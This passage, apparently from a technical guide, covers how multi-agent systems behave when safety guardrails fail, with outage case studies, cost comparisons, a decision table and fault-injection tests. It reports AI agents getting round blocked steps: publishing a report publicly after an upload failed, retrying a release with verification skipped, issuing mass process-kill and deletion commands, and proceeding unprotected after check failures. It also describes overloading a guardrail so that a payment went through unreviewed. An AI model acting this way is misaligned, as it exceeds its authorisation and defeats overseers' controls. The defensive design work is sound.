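One reported result is also evidence against independent errors. Patel and colleagues found that about 11% of votes were contested, such as those split 3–2. If five agents were each wrong 5% of the time independently, only about 2.3% of votes would split 3–2. The difference is probably because some actions are hard for every model. The comparison is rough, because one of their case studies also treats a 4–1 vote as contested.

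Their method also relies on wrong answers differing, so that none of them gets a majority. This may hold for an invoice total, which can be wrong in many ways. But a guardrail can only approve or refuse, so any two guardrails that are wrong about the same order give the same answer.

Mixing model families is still worthwhile because it lowers the correlation considerably in the paper's figures. To measure the effect, the purchasing company can test all three guardrails on the same 2,000 orders that its staff know are harmful. If the guardrails' errors are independent, two or more guardrails will approve about 15 of those orders. If the count is 50, the table above is a better guide than the one before it.

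### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Copies can also crash together. Google Cloud's policy-checking service, Service Control, helps check whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. Every region has its own copy and policy database, but on 12 June 2025 the copies crashed in region after region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

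On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region without problems because no existing policy used the check. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy and ran the new code, which couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted.

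Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many restarting copies read the same database at once that they overloaded it, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random, increasingly long intervals between attempts. The outage also took down the infrastructure behind Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

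Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can keep serving requests when one check fails. It also promised to roll out globally shared data gradually, to keep new code in critical programs off by default, and to audit its systems for places where random waits are missing.

Failing open is easier to justify for a quota check than for a payment check. The worst outcome of skipping a quota check is that a customer exceeds its computing allowance for a few hours, whereas the purchasing company may never recover a mistaken payment.

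### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its modules scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The module depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits its machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, and the file began to fill with duplicate entries. It normally lists about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the program that routes traffic crashed. Cloudflare (2025) called the resulting outage its worst since 2019.

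The engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first only some of the files were bad. The network failed each time a bad file went out and recovered when a good one followed, which led the team to suspect an attack. The gradual update gave no protection, because each bad file still went to every machine. The company's account gives the start time as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back by 17:06.

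Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing software at the time. The newer version returned errors, while the older one stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Running both versions changed how the service failed but didn't prevent the failure. If a purchasing guardrail refused every order when data was missing, the failure would be similarly hard to spot, because a monitor that only counts errors would show the guardrail as healthy.

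The company's first list of repairs included checking its own configuration files as strictly as user input and adding more off switches. On 5 December, before it had finished these repairs, another rapid configuration change affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026).

By May 2026, Cloudflare had completed a larger programme of repairs. It now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. A machine that can't read a new file keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, the bot module fails open so that websites stay reachable. For other critical products, Cloudflare's teams decided case by case whether to fail open or closed.

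### What the copies had in common

Google had a copy of its checking service in each region, and Cloudflare had one on every machine, but all the copies ran the same code and received the same bad data almost at once. For this kind of fault, the share of failures that hit every copy is 100%.

A backup can have the same weakness as the equipment it backs up. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in Britain lost the electricity feed it was using while a second feed was disconnected for repairs. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. According to Google Cloud, they ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the supply side of the disconnected feed. Both controllers therefore registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The disruption lasted over six hours.

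The repairs had removed one layer of protection before the fault occurred. The purchasing company also loses a layer whenever its engineers take a guardrail offline for an update, so they should do this when few orders are arriving.

### Releasing changes safely

A simple check could have caught both bad files, since one had blank fields and the other had too many entries. Before the purchasing company's policy engine accepts a new configuration file, it should confirm that it can read the file, that every required field has a value and that the file is within its size limit. It should then test the new rules on a few dozen past orders, including some it should approve and some it should refuse. If the file fails any of these tests, the policy engine keeps the last working version and alerts an engineer, so an error in the file delays the rule change without stopping the forty workers.

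The last working version should be stored on the same machine, so that returning to it doesn't depend on another service. But that version may be out of date. If the new file was meant to remove a fraudulent supplier, the old one still allows orders from that supplier.

Validation can't catch every mistake. A file that accidentally leaves out half the approved suppliers is still readable, and the sample orders may not include any of the missing ones. Releasing changes in stages limits the damage. The company might apply new rules to one worker for half an hour, then to ten, then to all forty. If a mistake takes half an hour to notice, the company would lose half an agent-hour in the first stage, compared with 20 if all the workers had received the change together. The two guardrails should also never receive the same change at the same time.

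Each stage has to use the new rule. Google's code went through every region without trouble because nothing triggered it. The company could avoid the same problem by sending each stage a test order that the new rule applies to.

Staged release takes time, and some changes are urgent. Cloudflare, for example, sends its feature file out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But a pause of even five minutes between the first group of machines and the rest might have kept either the Cloudflare or the Google outage small. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, and Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes.

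Companies may be moving toward less testing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that AI tools were finding vulnerabilities so quickly that his company had to deploy fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before, according to *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026).

Microsoft had just had an outage that a staged release failed to prevent. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that the company's Exchange Online email service was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes on 12 and 13 November. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, attributed the outage to a defect in a change to the software on the company's gateway servers, which pass on network traffic. He said Microsoft had released the change over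 several weeks from July, and it caused no noticeable trouble for more than three months. The company's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines.

The defect appeared only when the servers became busier. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service had switched from an alternative gateway system back to the primary one, which also handled email. Nearly 14% of the primary system's capacity was already out of service. When some servers stopped responding, the automatic switching that normally protects Microsoft's service sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers were unresponsive, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure only for North America.

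### Separate capacity for groups of agents

Microsoft's barriers should have confined the failure to one group of servers, but they didn't. The company now plans to make its failure zones smaller and divide gateway capacity into separate portions, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

The purchasing company could divide its forty workers into four groups of ten and give each group its own copy of the guardrail that can return 25 verdicts a minute. If a worker in one group gets stuck in a loop and sends 1,000 requests a minute, the other three groups continue as normal. With one shared queue, all forty workers would wait behind those requests.

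The disadvantage is that a busy group can't use another group's spare capacity. Each group normally sends 20 requests a minute. If one group doubles to 40 while the others stay the same, the total is 100, which a single shared guardrail could just handle. With separate copies, the busy group's copy falls behind by 15 requests a minute while the other three are partly idle.

A compromise is to reserve 15 verdicts a minute for each group and share the remaining 40. The busy group can then get all 40 verdicts it needs. If one group's requests grow out of control, they can use up the shared capacity, but the other groups still get 15 verdicts a minute each, three-quarters of what they need. The repair agent should have a small separate reserve so it never has to wait behind orders for screws.

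Separate queues don't protect against a fault that all the groups share, such as an outage at the model provider. They are more useful if the company also releases changes one group at a time. Cloudflare does this with the system that runs its customers' programs. It keeps separate copies for different sets of customers and updates the non-paying customers' copy first, so a bad change should affect only a small percentage of them before the system reverses it.

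### Load limits

A load limit makes a service turn away requests once it has as much work as it can finish in time. The purchasing guardrail can't meet the workers' 30-second deadline for a request with 50 others ahead of it, so once its queue reaches about 50, it should immediately answer "busy" to new requests instead of queueing them. The worker must treat "busy" as a missing answer, not a refusal, and return the order to the coordinator.

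The company could also limit each worker to six requests a minute. The average worker sends two, so this would leave room for busy periods and still stop a worker stuck in a loop from flooding the guardrail. But if one event made all forty workers busy at once, they could still send 240 requests a minute, more than twice what the guardrail can handle, so the company would still need the limit on the queue.

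Load limits keep the guardrail useful during a surge, but they don't reduce the amount of work. Orders the guardrail turns away collect at the coordinator, which should resend the urgent ones first when the guardrail has capacity.

### Local copies of the policy

The purchasing rules change perhaps a few times a week, but the workers consult them 80 times a minute. If each worker's machine has its own copy of the rules and a small program to apply them, the workers can continue when the central policy engine or the network to it fails. This works for explicit rules such as those in *NOMOS*, which can be applied without a language model. Local copies would keep the workers running through most of the policy engine's 4.4 hours of downtime a year.

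Local copies can go out of date. If the company removes a supplier at 10:00 and one machine has lost its connection, its worker may keep ordering from that supplier. Each copy should have an expiry time, after which the worker stops. With an expiry of four hours, workers could continue through most outages, and none would use a copy more than four hours out of date.

A plain copy doesn't work for rules that depend on a total that changes with every order. If a department has $10,000 left and all forty machines have a copy of that figure, the workers could together spend $400,000 before anyone noticed. The company could instead give each worker an allowance of $250, but a worker that needs to place a $300 order would have to wait.

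During Cloudflare's outage, most people who tried to log in through its Access service got an error page, but those who had already logged in could carry on. Similarly, a worker whose token is valid for another hour can keep working through a short failure of the identity service, but the company can't easily cancel the token during that hour if the worker misbehaves.

Local copies also let a bad file cause failures in more places. Google's regional databases held local copies of its policies, and the system that updated them sent the blank fields to every region.

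### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in front of the guardrail counts recent errors and timeouts. If it counts ten within a minute, for example, it opens, blocking further calls and immediately signaling to the workers that the guardrail is unavailable. It then lets one test call through each minute and gradually restores normal traffic once the guardrail responds correctly.

A circuit breaker shared by all the workers prevents most of the pile-up of repeated requests that can prolong an outage. In a ten-minute outage, about 40 requests would time out at the start, followed by one test a minute, for a total of roughly 50. If the workers kept retrying every 30 seconds, they would send 800. With the breaker, they would also free their locks and task slots sooner.

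A badly designed breaker can cause an outage. If the guardrail fails only on invoices in Japanese, ten such invoices within a minute would cut off all forty workers, including those ordering screws. Separate breakers for each group of workers or type of request would limit the outage. Refusals must not count as errors, or a run of harmful orders would make a working guardrail look broken.

It can be hard to decide which errors a circuit breaker should count. When Google's safety filter failed in February 2026, pay-as-you-go customers mostly received error code 429, according to Google Cloud. That code usually means that a customer has reached its own usage limit. A breaker that didn't count it would have kept sending requests to a service that couldn't answer them.

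The breaker also shouldn't restore traffic too soon. When Cloudflare's network alternated between good and bad files, a single successful test could have come just before the next failure. Requiring several successes over about ten minutes is safer, though it makes the halt slightly longer.

An open breaker can signal the load balancer to use the second guardrail, if that guardrail has the capacity. If the second guardrail is also down, the worker is notified quickly but still has no verdict on its order.

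## Deciding what agents may do while a check is unavailable

Even two guardrails from different providers will sometimes be down together, so the purchasing company has to decide beforehand what its workers may do then. It should decide separately for each kind of action, by comparing the risk of allowing the action with the loss from blocking it. A single rule for the whole system would be simpler, but it would treat a price lookup like a $20,000 payment. After their outages, Google chose to fail open for a quota check, and Cloudflare's teams decided case by case.

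### Comparing the two costs

The comparison requires estimates of the chance that an action is harmful, the share of harmful actions the guardrail would catch, the damage a harmful action does, and the damage from delaying a legitimate one.

- expected harm of allowing = chance of harm × catch rate × damage
- expected cost of blocking = chance that the action is legitimate × cost of delay

The first line includes the catch rate because even a working guardrail misses some harmful actions, so an outage adds only the harm that the guardrail would have stopped.

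Suppose the guardrail catches 90% of harmful actions. A catalogue lookup is almost always harmless, but a worker might put a confidential price in the search text. If 0.01% of lookups are harmful, the damage is $50 and a delay costs $0.50, then:

- allowing: 0.0001 × 0.9 × $50 = $0.0045
- blocking: 0.9999 × $0.50 ≈ $0.50

Allowing the lookup costs less than a hundredth as much as blocking it. For a payment with a 0.1% chance of harm, $20,000 in damage and a delay cost of $2, the result is the opposite:

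- allowing: 0.001 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $18
- blocking: 0.999 × $2 ≈ $2

These chances describe ordinary days. If an attacker caused the outage to get harmful calls past the guardrail, the share of harmful calls could be much higher. If 5% of lookups were harmful, allowing a lookup would cost an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $50 = $2.25, while blocking it would cost 0.95 × $0.50, or about $0.48, so the company should block lookups too. Blocking costs less than allowing once more than about 1.1% of lookups are harmful.

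In the first few minutes, the company may not know what caused the outage. If it puts the chance of an attack at 10%, the expected share of harmful lookups is about 0.5% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.01%), and allowing lookups is still cheaper than blocking them. Blocking becomes cheaper when the chance of an attack is above 22%. A guardrail failure is more suspicious when the guardrail's model provider is working normally than during a provider-wide outage.

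Even without an attacker, agents can also cause more harm during a failure, because they look for another way to finish the job. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the programming agent's commands in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose software release failed a check and who tried again with an option that skipped verification. The company's estimates are safer because the purchasing workers have no other route to the suppliers.

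### How far to trust the estimates

A 90% catch rate is realistic on some tests and far too high on others. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands researchers had planted. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation using 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't check file edits inside a project. Anthropic published its figures to support making auto mode the default, and the independent evaluation used cases chosen to be hard. The purchasing company can't infer from any of these rates how many harmful orders its own guardrail would catch.

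The payment decision doesn't depend on a precise catch rate. If the guardrail caught only 19% of harmful payments, the expected harm of allowing a payment without the check would be $3.80, more than the $2 cost of delaying it. Allowing payments costs less than delaying them only if the catch rate is below about 10%, and a guardrail that poor offers little protection even when it is running.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it changes during an outage. A figure of $2 may be right for the first hour, but if the supplier charges a $50 late fee at midnight, waiting past midnight costs more than the $18 risk. A person could check the few invoices due that day.

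The damage estimate has to include how far the harm spreads. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates expected harm as probability times severity times reach. A wrong bank account number on one supplier's invoice misdirects one payment, but in shared memory it could misdirect every payment to that supplier.

An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. If workers made 100 payments without the guardrail, the extra expected loss would be $1,800. The company would most likely lose nothing extra, but it would have about a 9% chance of losing $20,000 or more. A small company that couldn't survive such a loss might block payments even if allowing them were slightly better on average.

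### Rules and earlier approvals

While the guardrail is down, the purchasing company can use a simpler check instead of blocking actions or allowing them unchecked. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running many agents that includes fixed local rules for when remote models are unavailable. The company's policy engine already applies rules to every call, so the backup rules have to be stricter. They might allow a payment only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery record, and the supplier's bank details haven't changed for 90 days.

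*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules can't judge an action in its context. A fraudster who knows about a real delivery could send a matching invoice before the supplier does. The rules also have to be nearly as good as the guardrail before they change the payment decision. If the guardrail would have caught everything the rules catch, the rules need to stop 80% of harmful payments to bring the remaining risk down to $2.

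The backup could also be a person. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code starts a session in Manual mode if auto mode isn't available, so the user approves commands instead. But people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a buyer spending the company's money. But a careful buyer who spends five minutes on each order can check only 12 orders an hour, while the forty workers make 4,800 calls in that time.

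Some actions may already have approval when the outage begins. For example, on Monday the guardrail could approve a standing order for screws until Friday. The approval should name the supplier, item, quantity, price and bank account, because a broad approval might cover an order that nobody considered. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* for AegisAgent, an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls, describes a strict version. The software computes a fingerprint of the exact action a person approved, and refuses to proceed if the action has changed or the approval has expired or already been used.

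Even a narrow approval can become outdated. If the company learns on Wednesday that the screw supplier is going bankrupt, Monday's approval still allows the order unless somebody cancels it. An approval that expires sooner reduces this risk but covers less of a long outage.

### Reversible actions and lower limits

The company could allow only actions it has confirmed it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A correction to an internal stock record can meet all three conditions. An order sent to a supplier fails the last condition, even if the supplier accepts cancellations, because the supplier may already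 have turned away another customer.

Restoring a saved copy can also be dangerous. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased changes someone else had made later. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. If a purchasing worker corrects the stock of bolts at 10:05 and a warehouse records a delivery at 10:20, restoring the 10:00 version erases the record of the delivery.

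Reviewers may disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and a coauthor then rated a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. *AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguishes between being able to restore a system's data and being able to undo the real consequences. For example, a refund returns the company's money but doesn't make up for a week without parts.

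An action's reach matters as well, and *Ajar* (2026) grades agents' calls by both reach and reversibility. A wrong stock figure is easy to correct until forty workers have placed orders based on it.

*SafeHarness* (2026) removes an agent's permissions in steps, disabling destructive tools first, then network tools, then tools that run code, until the agent can only read. It restores one step after a set number of safe actions in a row, such as five. Detected attacks, not outages, trigger these steps. In an outage, five harmless lookups would not show whether the guardrail was working again, so the company should restore permissions only after the guardrail has returned several correct verdicts on test orders.

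A lower spending limit on payments directly reduces the possible damage. If a payment has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and delaying it costs $2, allowing it is cheaper when the possible damage is below about $2,200. But a limit on each payment isn't enough, because if all 80 calls a minute were payments of $2,000, the workers would spend $160,000 a minute. The company also needs a limit on the total, such as $10,000 for the whole outage, split into $250 for each worker. A fraudster who learns the limit can send invoices just below it, which raises the chance that a small payment is harmful.

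### Waiting, reviewing and stopping safely

Queueing holds an order until the guardrail returns, so the order still gets the full check but is delayed. An order can become wrong while it waits, because the price may rise, another worker may buy the same part, or the factory may no longer need it. The worker should compare each queued order with current prices and stock before sending it to the guardrail, and drop orders that have passed their deadline. A queue also leaves a backlog, which in the earlier example took 40 minutes to clear after a ten-minute outage.

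Reviewing actions afterwards avoids the wait, but it can't stop harm that has already happened. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reports a formal result that neither review nor the ability to undo can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Later review suits actions such as lookups, where a bad pattern is worth finding but a single mistake does little harm. The review also uses guardrail capacity that any orders still waiting would need.

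The records for such a review should show why the usual check was unavailable. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that logs what triggered each fallback. The log separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action to offer, because different teams have to fix them.

An agent in the middle of a job may have to complete a few steps before it can stop. A purchasing worker that has just paid a supplier should record the payment, release its locks and return the task to the coordinator. Some systems can't stop safely where they are, such as a Waymo car in the middle of a junction.

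*AuthGuard-R* gives robots a short list of emergency actions that stay available when its gate rejects everything else. In normal operation, the gate compares every action the language model proposes with an operator-signed mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and time limits. If the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not act on the model's raw output.

Agents can use the emergency list to get around the gate. In one early test, a robot proposed returning to base and the gate accepted, because the mission's designers had forgotten to require that the battery be low. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The purchasing company's list needs similar conditions. A worker may record a payment without the guardrail only if the bank confirms that the payment went out.

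*AuthGuard-R* reports 240 trials in which attackers tried to change a robot's mission. The language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. The gate was working during these trials, so they don't show whether the emergency actions would keep a robot safe during an outage.

Software outside the workers, such as the circuit breaker in front of the guardrail, should decide when the company's fallback rules apply. A worker that could declare the guardrail down could give itself looser rules. The system should also record when it is running under fallback rules, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends, so that nobody mistakes that period for normal operation.

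### A deliberately overloaded guardrail

Looser rules during an outage give attackers a reason to cause one, but strict rules let them halt the agents' work the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested both outcomes in June 2026 by overloading a language-model guardrail that judged each of an agent's actions. The agent attempted ten tasks on a test shopping site, such as searching for products and checking out.

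The agent completed five of the ten tasks under normal conditions. With the guardrail overloaded, it completed four when it waited for checks with no fixed time limit. When the researchers let actions proceed after a 30-second timeout, it completed six, including a checkout in which ten checks timed out and the agent submitted a payment the guardrail had not reviewed. When a timeout blocked the action instead, the agent completed three tasks, and timeouts blocked 34 of its 55 actions.

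The agent did better by one task with an overloaded guardrail than with a working one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the guardrail had been blocking some legitimate actions, which the timeouts let through, but a difference of one task could easily be chance. Even the gap between six and three is weak evidence. By a rough calculation, samples this small would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time if the two timeout rules were equally good. The unreviewed payment is more informative because it shows directly what a fail-open timeout can let through.

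In another experiment, a coordinator and four workers shared one guardrail. A single check took more than 12 minutes, throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds. The workers could continue once the guardrail reached their requests, so this was a slowdown rather than a deadlock. In the purchasing system, though, waits that long would exceed the 30-second timeout, and a fail-closed rule would send all waiting orders back to the coordinator.

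Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker wins under any fixed timeout rule, either by getting actions through unchecked or by stopping the agent. That is true of a rule that treats every action alike. They didn't test a rule that lets the agent keep searching for products but holds payments. An attacker could still delay purchases under such a rule, but could not use a timeout to get a payment approved.

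### The case for strict fail-closed rules

Supporters of failing closed argue that a company can recover from downtime but not from every harmful action. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks programmers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an unreadable answer or can't be reached. The paper's justification is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

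Recent incidents show how serious agents' mistakes can be. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The problem there was the misconfiguration, so the breaches aren't direct evidence about unavailable checks. In a more relevant incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If the classifier had been down and the system had failed open, the commands would presumably have run.

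A strict rule is also easier to explain and test than a table of exceptions, since every missing verdict should have the same result. But the code may not follow the rule. In the fail-open program that Weng and colleagues described, the policy check could end in six ways, and five of them allowed the action.

The argument for blocking calls because downtime is recoverable is convincing for payments and data leaks, where the damage is large and often permanent. It is much weaker for lookups. If all the workers' calls were lookups, blocking them during the guardrail's 44 hours of annual downtime would cost about $105,000, while allowing them would add about $950 in expected harm.

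### The case against

Stopping can also cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a control system for robots that fails closed by default, but acknowledges that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations". Failing closed stops the most actions when every action goes through one check. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design that puts the check inside the operating system. If the model that judges tool calls becomes unavailable, the system denies all of them until the model recovers.

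Suppose the purchasing company's factory will stop within the hour unless a worker orders a part, and each stopped hour costs $5,000. The expected harm of allowing a $20,000 order without the guardrail is still only $18, so under a strict rule the company would lose thousands of dollars to avoid it. But workers shouldn't be able to bypass the guardrail just by calling an order urgent, since a fraudster would call it urgent too. Instead, the coordinator could confirm the shortage from stock records and then phone a buyer, who can check one order in a few minutes.

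Critics also warn that staff will turn off a check that keeps stopping their work. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass them.

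These users were reacting to frequent prompts, not outages, and clicking "don't ask again" is a much smaller step than turning off every check. The figures therefore suggest how people respond to repeated interruptions, but the purchasing company can't use them to estimate how often its staff would disable a guardrail. Still, disabling it even once could leave the workers unchecked for longer than a year of failing open would. If a manager turned the guardrail off for one week after a frustrating outage, the workers would run unchecked for 168 hours, compared with about 44 hours a year if the system failed open during every guardrail outage.

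Restricting who can disable the guardrail helps, but managers will still be under pressure to disable it if buyers can't even look up prices. It is better to block every action by default except those on a short list. Waghmare and Sufi are similarly cautious with tools they don't recognise, which they put in the least reversible class. During certain failures, AegisAgent allows low-risk reads and denies everything else. Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside a project skip the auto mode classifier even when it is working, although the independent test suggests that the exception for edits is too broad.

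### The decision table for the purchasing system

The table below applies when both guardrails are down and the other four checks are working. Each of those four needs its own rule. If the policy engine fails, workers can use a local copy of its rules for up to four hours. If the audit log fails, workers can continue lookups if they record them on their own machines, but orders and payments have to wait. If the identity service fails, workers can continue only until their tokens expire. If the coordinator fails, workers finish the step they are on and start nothing new.

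All figures are illustrative and assume a 90% catch rate. The last column also assumes 5% of actions are harmful. After four hours, the workers stop unless an operator renews the exceptions.

| Action | Chance of harm | Damage | Expected harm if allowed | Cost of waiting | Guardrails down, no sign of attack | Attack suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a catalogue price | 0.01% | $50 | $0.0045 | $0.50 | Allow; review a sample later | Hold |
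| Pay an invoice of up to $250 | 0.1% | $250 | $0.23 | $2 | Allow if it matches an order and a delivery, up to $10,000 in total | Hold |
| Pay a $20,000 invoice | 0.1% | $20,000 | $18 | $2 | Queue; a person checks invoices due that day | Hold; a person phones the supplier about urgent invoices |
| Place a $5,000 order | 0.1% | $5,000 | $4.50 | $1 | Queue; compare with current prices and stock before sending | Hold |
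| Order a part the factory needs within the hour | 0.1% | $20,000 | $18 | $5,000 | A buyer approves it by phone | A buyer confirms the shortage with the factory, then approves it |
| Cancel an order | 0.1% | $500 | $0.45 | $5 | Allow up to 20 an hour in total | Hold |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1% | $100,000 | $900 | $5 | Hold | Hold |
| Record a payment already sent | 0.01% | $100 | $0.01 | $200 | Allow if the bank confirms the payment | Allow if the bank confirms the payment |
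| Restart a guardrail | 0.01% | $1,000 | $0.09 | $40 a minute | Allow one fixed command | An engineer investigates, then runs the command |
| Anything else | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hold | Hold |

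## Testing for a system-wide halt and recovering from one

The purchasing company's decision table sets out what workers should do while the guardrails are down, but the software may do something else. The company can check with fault injection, which means breaking each check on purpose and recording what happens.

### Breaking each check on purpose

The tests need a copy of the whole system, connected to dummy suppliers and a dummy bank. Tasks should arrive at the usual 80 a minute whether or not workers are free, because a test that waits for free workers would understate the delays. About one order in twenty should be harmful, such as a payment to a supplier the company has removed, so that the engineers can see whether the system blocks it.

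A small program placed between the workers and each checking service can imitate the faults. For the guardrail, the engineers would:

- make it unreachable by blocking every connection
- slow its replies, first by 60 seconds, which is twice the workers' timeout, and then by 20 seconds, which is within it
- garble its replies by cutting them short, adding extra text or sending nothing
- overload it with 150 requests a minute, when it can handle 100

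The 20-second delay would leave the company short of workers, but it is easy to leave out of the test because no call fails. Each call would take 35 seconds instead of 15, so 80 calls a minute would need about 47 workers, and the company has 40. Some of the garbled replies should report success. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested whether agents wrongly blame safety rules for ordinary faults by replacing tools' replies with empty or incomplete ones that all carried a success code.

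Each fault lasts ten minutes. Five services and four kinds of fault make 20 tests, which take about 27 hours if each includes ten minutes of normal operation beforehand and an hour for recovery. Testing every pair of services with every combination of their faults would add 160 more. The company can start with the pairs of components that its dependency table shows sharing a resource: the coordinator and policy engine (one configuration file), the guardrail and the workers' models (one account key), and the audit log and shared memory (one database). It should then take down the whole cloud region.

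The engineers should follow a fixed plan so that they can repeat a test exactly after a repair. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching between model providers, sets the point of failure and the backup provider for each of 150 conversations. The engineers also need to confirm that each fault took effect, because a test in which it didn't would look like a pass. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, scheduled 16,200 runs with faults, but in 318 of them the fault never reached its target.

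### Measures and pass marks

The pass marks in this table are illustrative. They apply to a ten-minute failure of one service.

| Measure | How to count it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stopped | Workers that finish nothing for five minutes while work that the decision table allows is waiting | At most 2 of 40 |
| Actions that ran unchecked | Actions in the dummy suppliers' and bank's records that have no verdict and that the decision table doesn't allow | 0 |
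| Locks left held | Locks still in place two minutes after the worker returned its task to the coordinator | 0 |
| Orders lost or repeated | Difference between the tasks sent in and the orders completed, waiting or refused for a stated reason | 0 |
| Time until staff noticed | From the start of the fault until an engineer responds to an alert | 5 minutes |
| Time to full recovery | From the service's return until the backlog is gone and new tasks wait no longer than usual | 75 minutes |

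If the coordinator fails, all forty workers should stop, and the first measure allows for this because no permitted work is waiting. The fourth measure would detect orders that the policy engine drops when it can't read a reply. To measure how quickly staff notice a halt, the company has to run some tests without warning them, including at night.

The count of unchecked actions should come from the dummy suppliers and bank because the system's own logs can be wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and asked five language models to diagnose them from the logs. In 25 cases, the guardrail had recorded a "pass" for a request it should have blocked. Each model listed this fault among its top three guesses in at most one of those cases. The best model's first guess was right for only 24.8% of all injected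 faults. An engineer who planted the harmful order would know at once that the "pass" was wrong.

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one clean run proves little. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made security checks fail during single-agent runs. In 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), the agent carried on without the protection after the failure. At that rate, engineers would need 17 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse. They also need runs with no fault for comparison, because agents in the study acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs in which every service worked.

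### A scanner that let everything through

*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*, an essay published on rajiv.com in August 2026, describes a check that failed open. The writer's scanner searched each commit (a set of changes to a program's code) for passwords and confidential text, using a list of things to look for from a helper program. When the helper crashed, it returned nothing, which the scanner treated as an empty list, so it let the commit through. A warning appeared on the screen, but nobody saw it.

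The computer had three copies of Python, the language the helper needed. The helper worked with the default copy, so the scanner worked in ordinary sessions. In sessions that used a copy missing a component the helper required, every commit passed unscanned.

A test that could have caught the fault has to vary two things, the state of the helper and the content of the commit:

| | Harmless commit | Commit with a fake password |
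|---|---|---|
| Helper working | Allow | Block |
| Helper broken | Block | Block |

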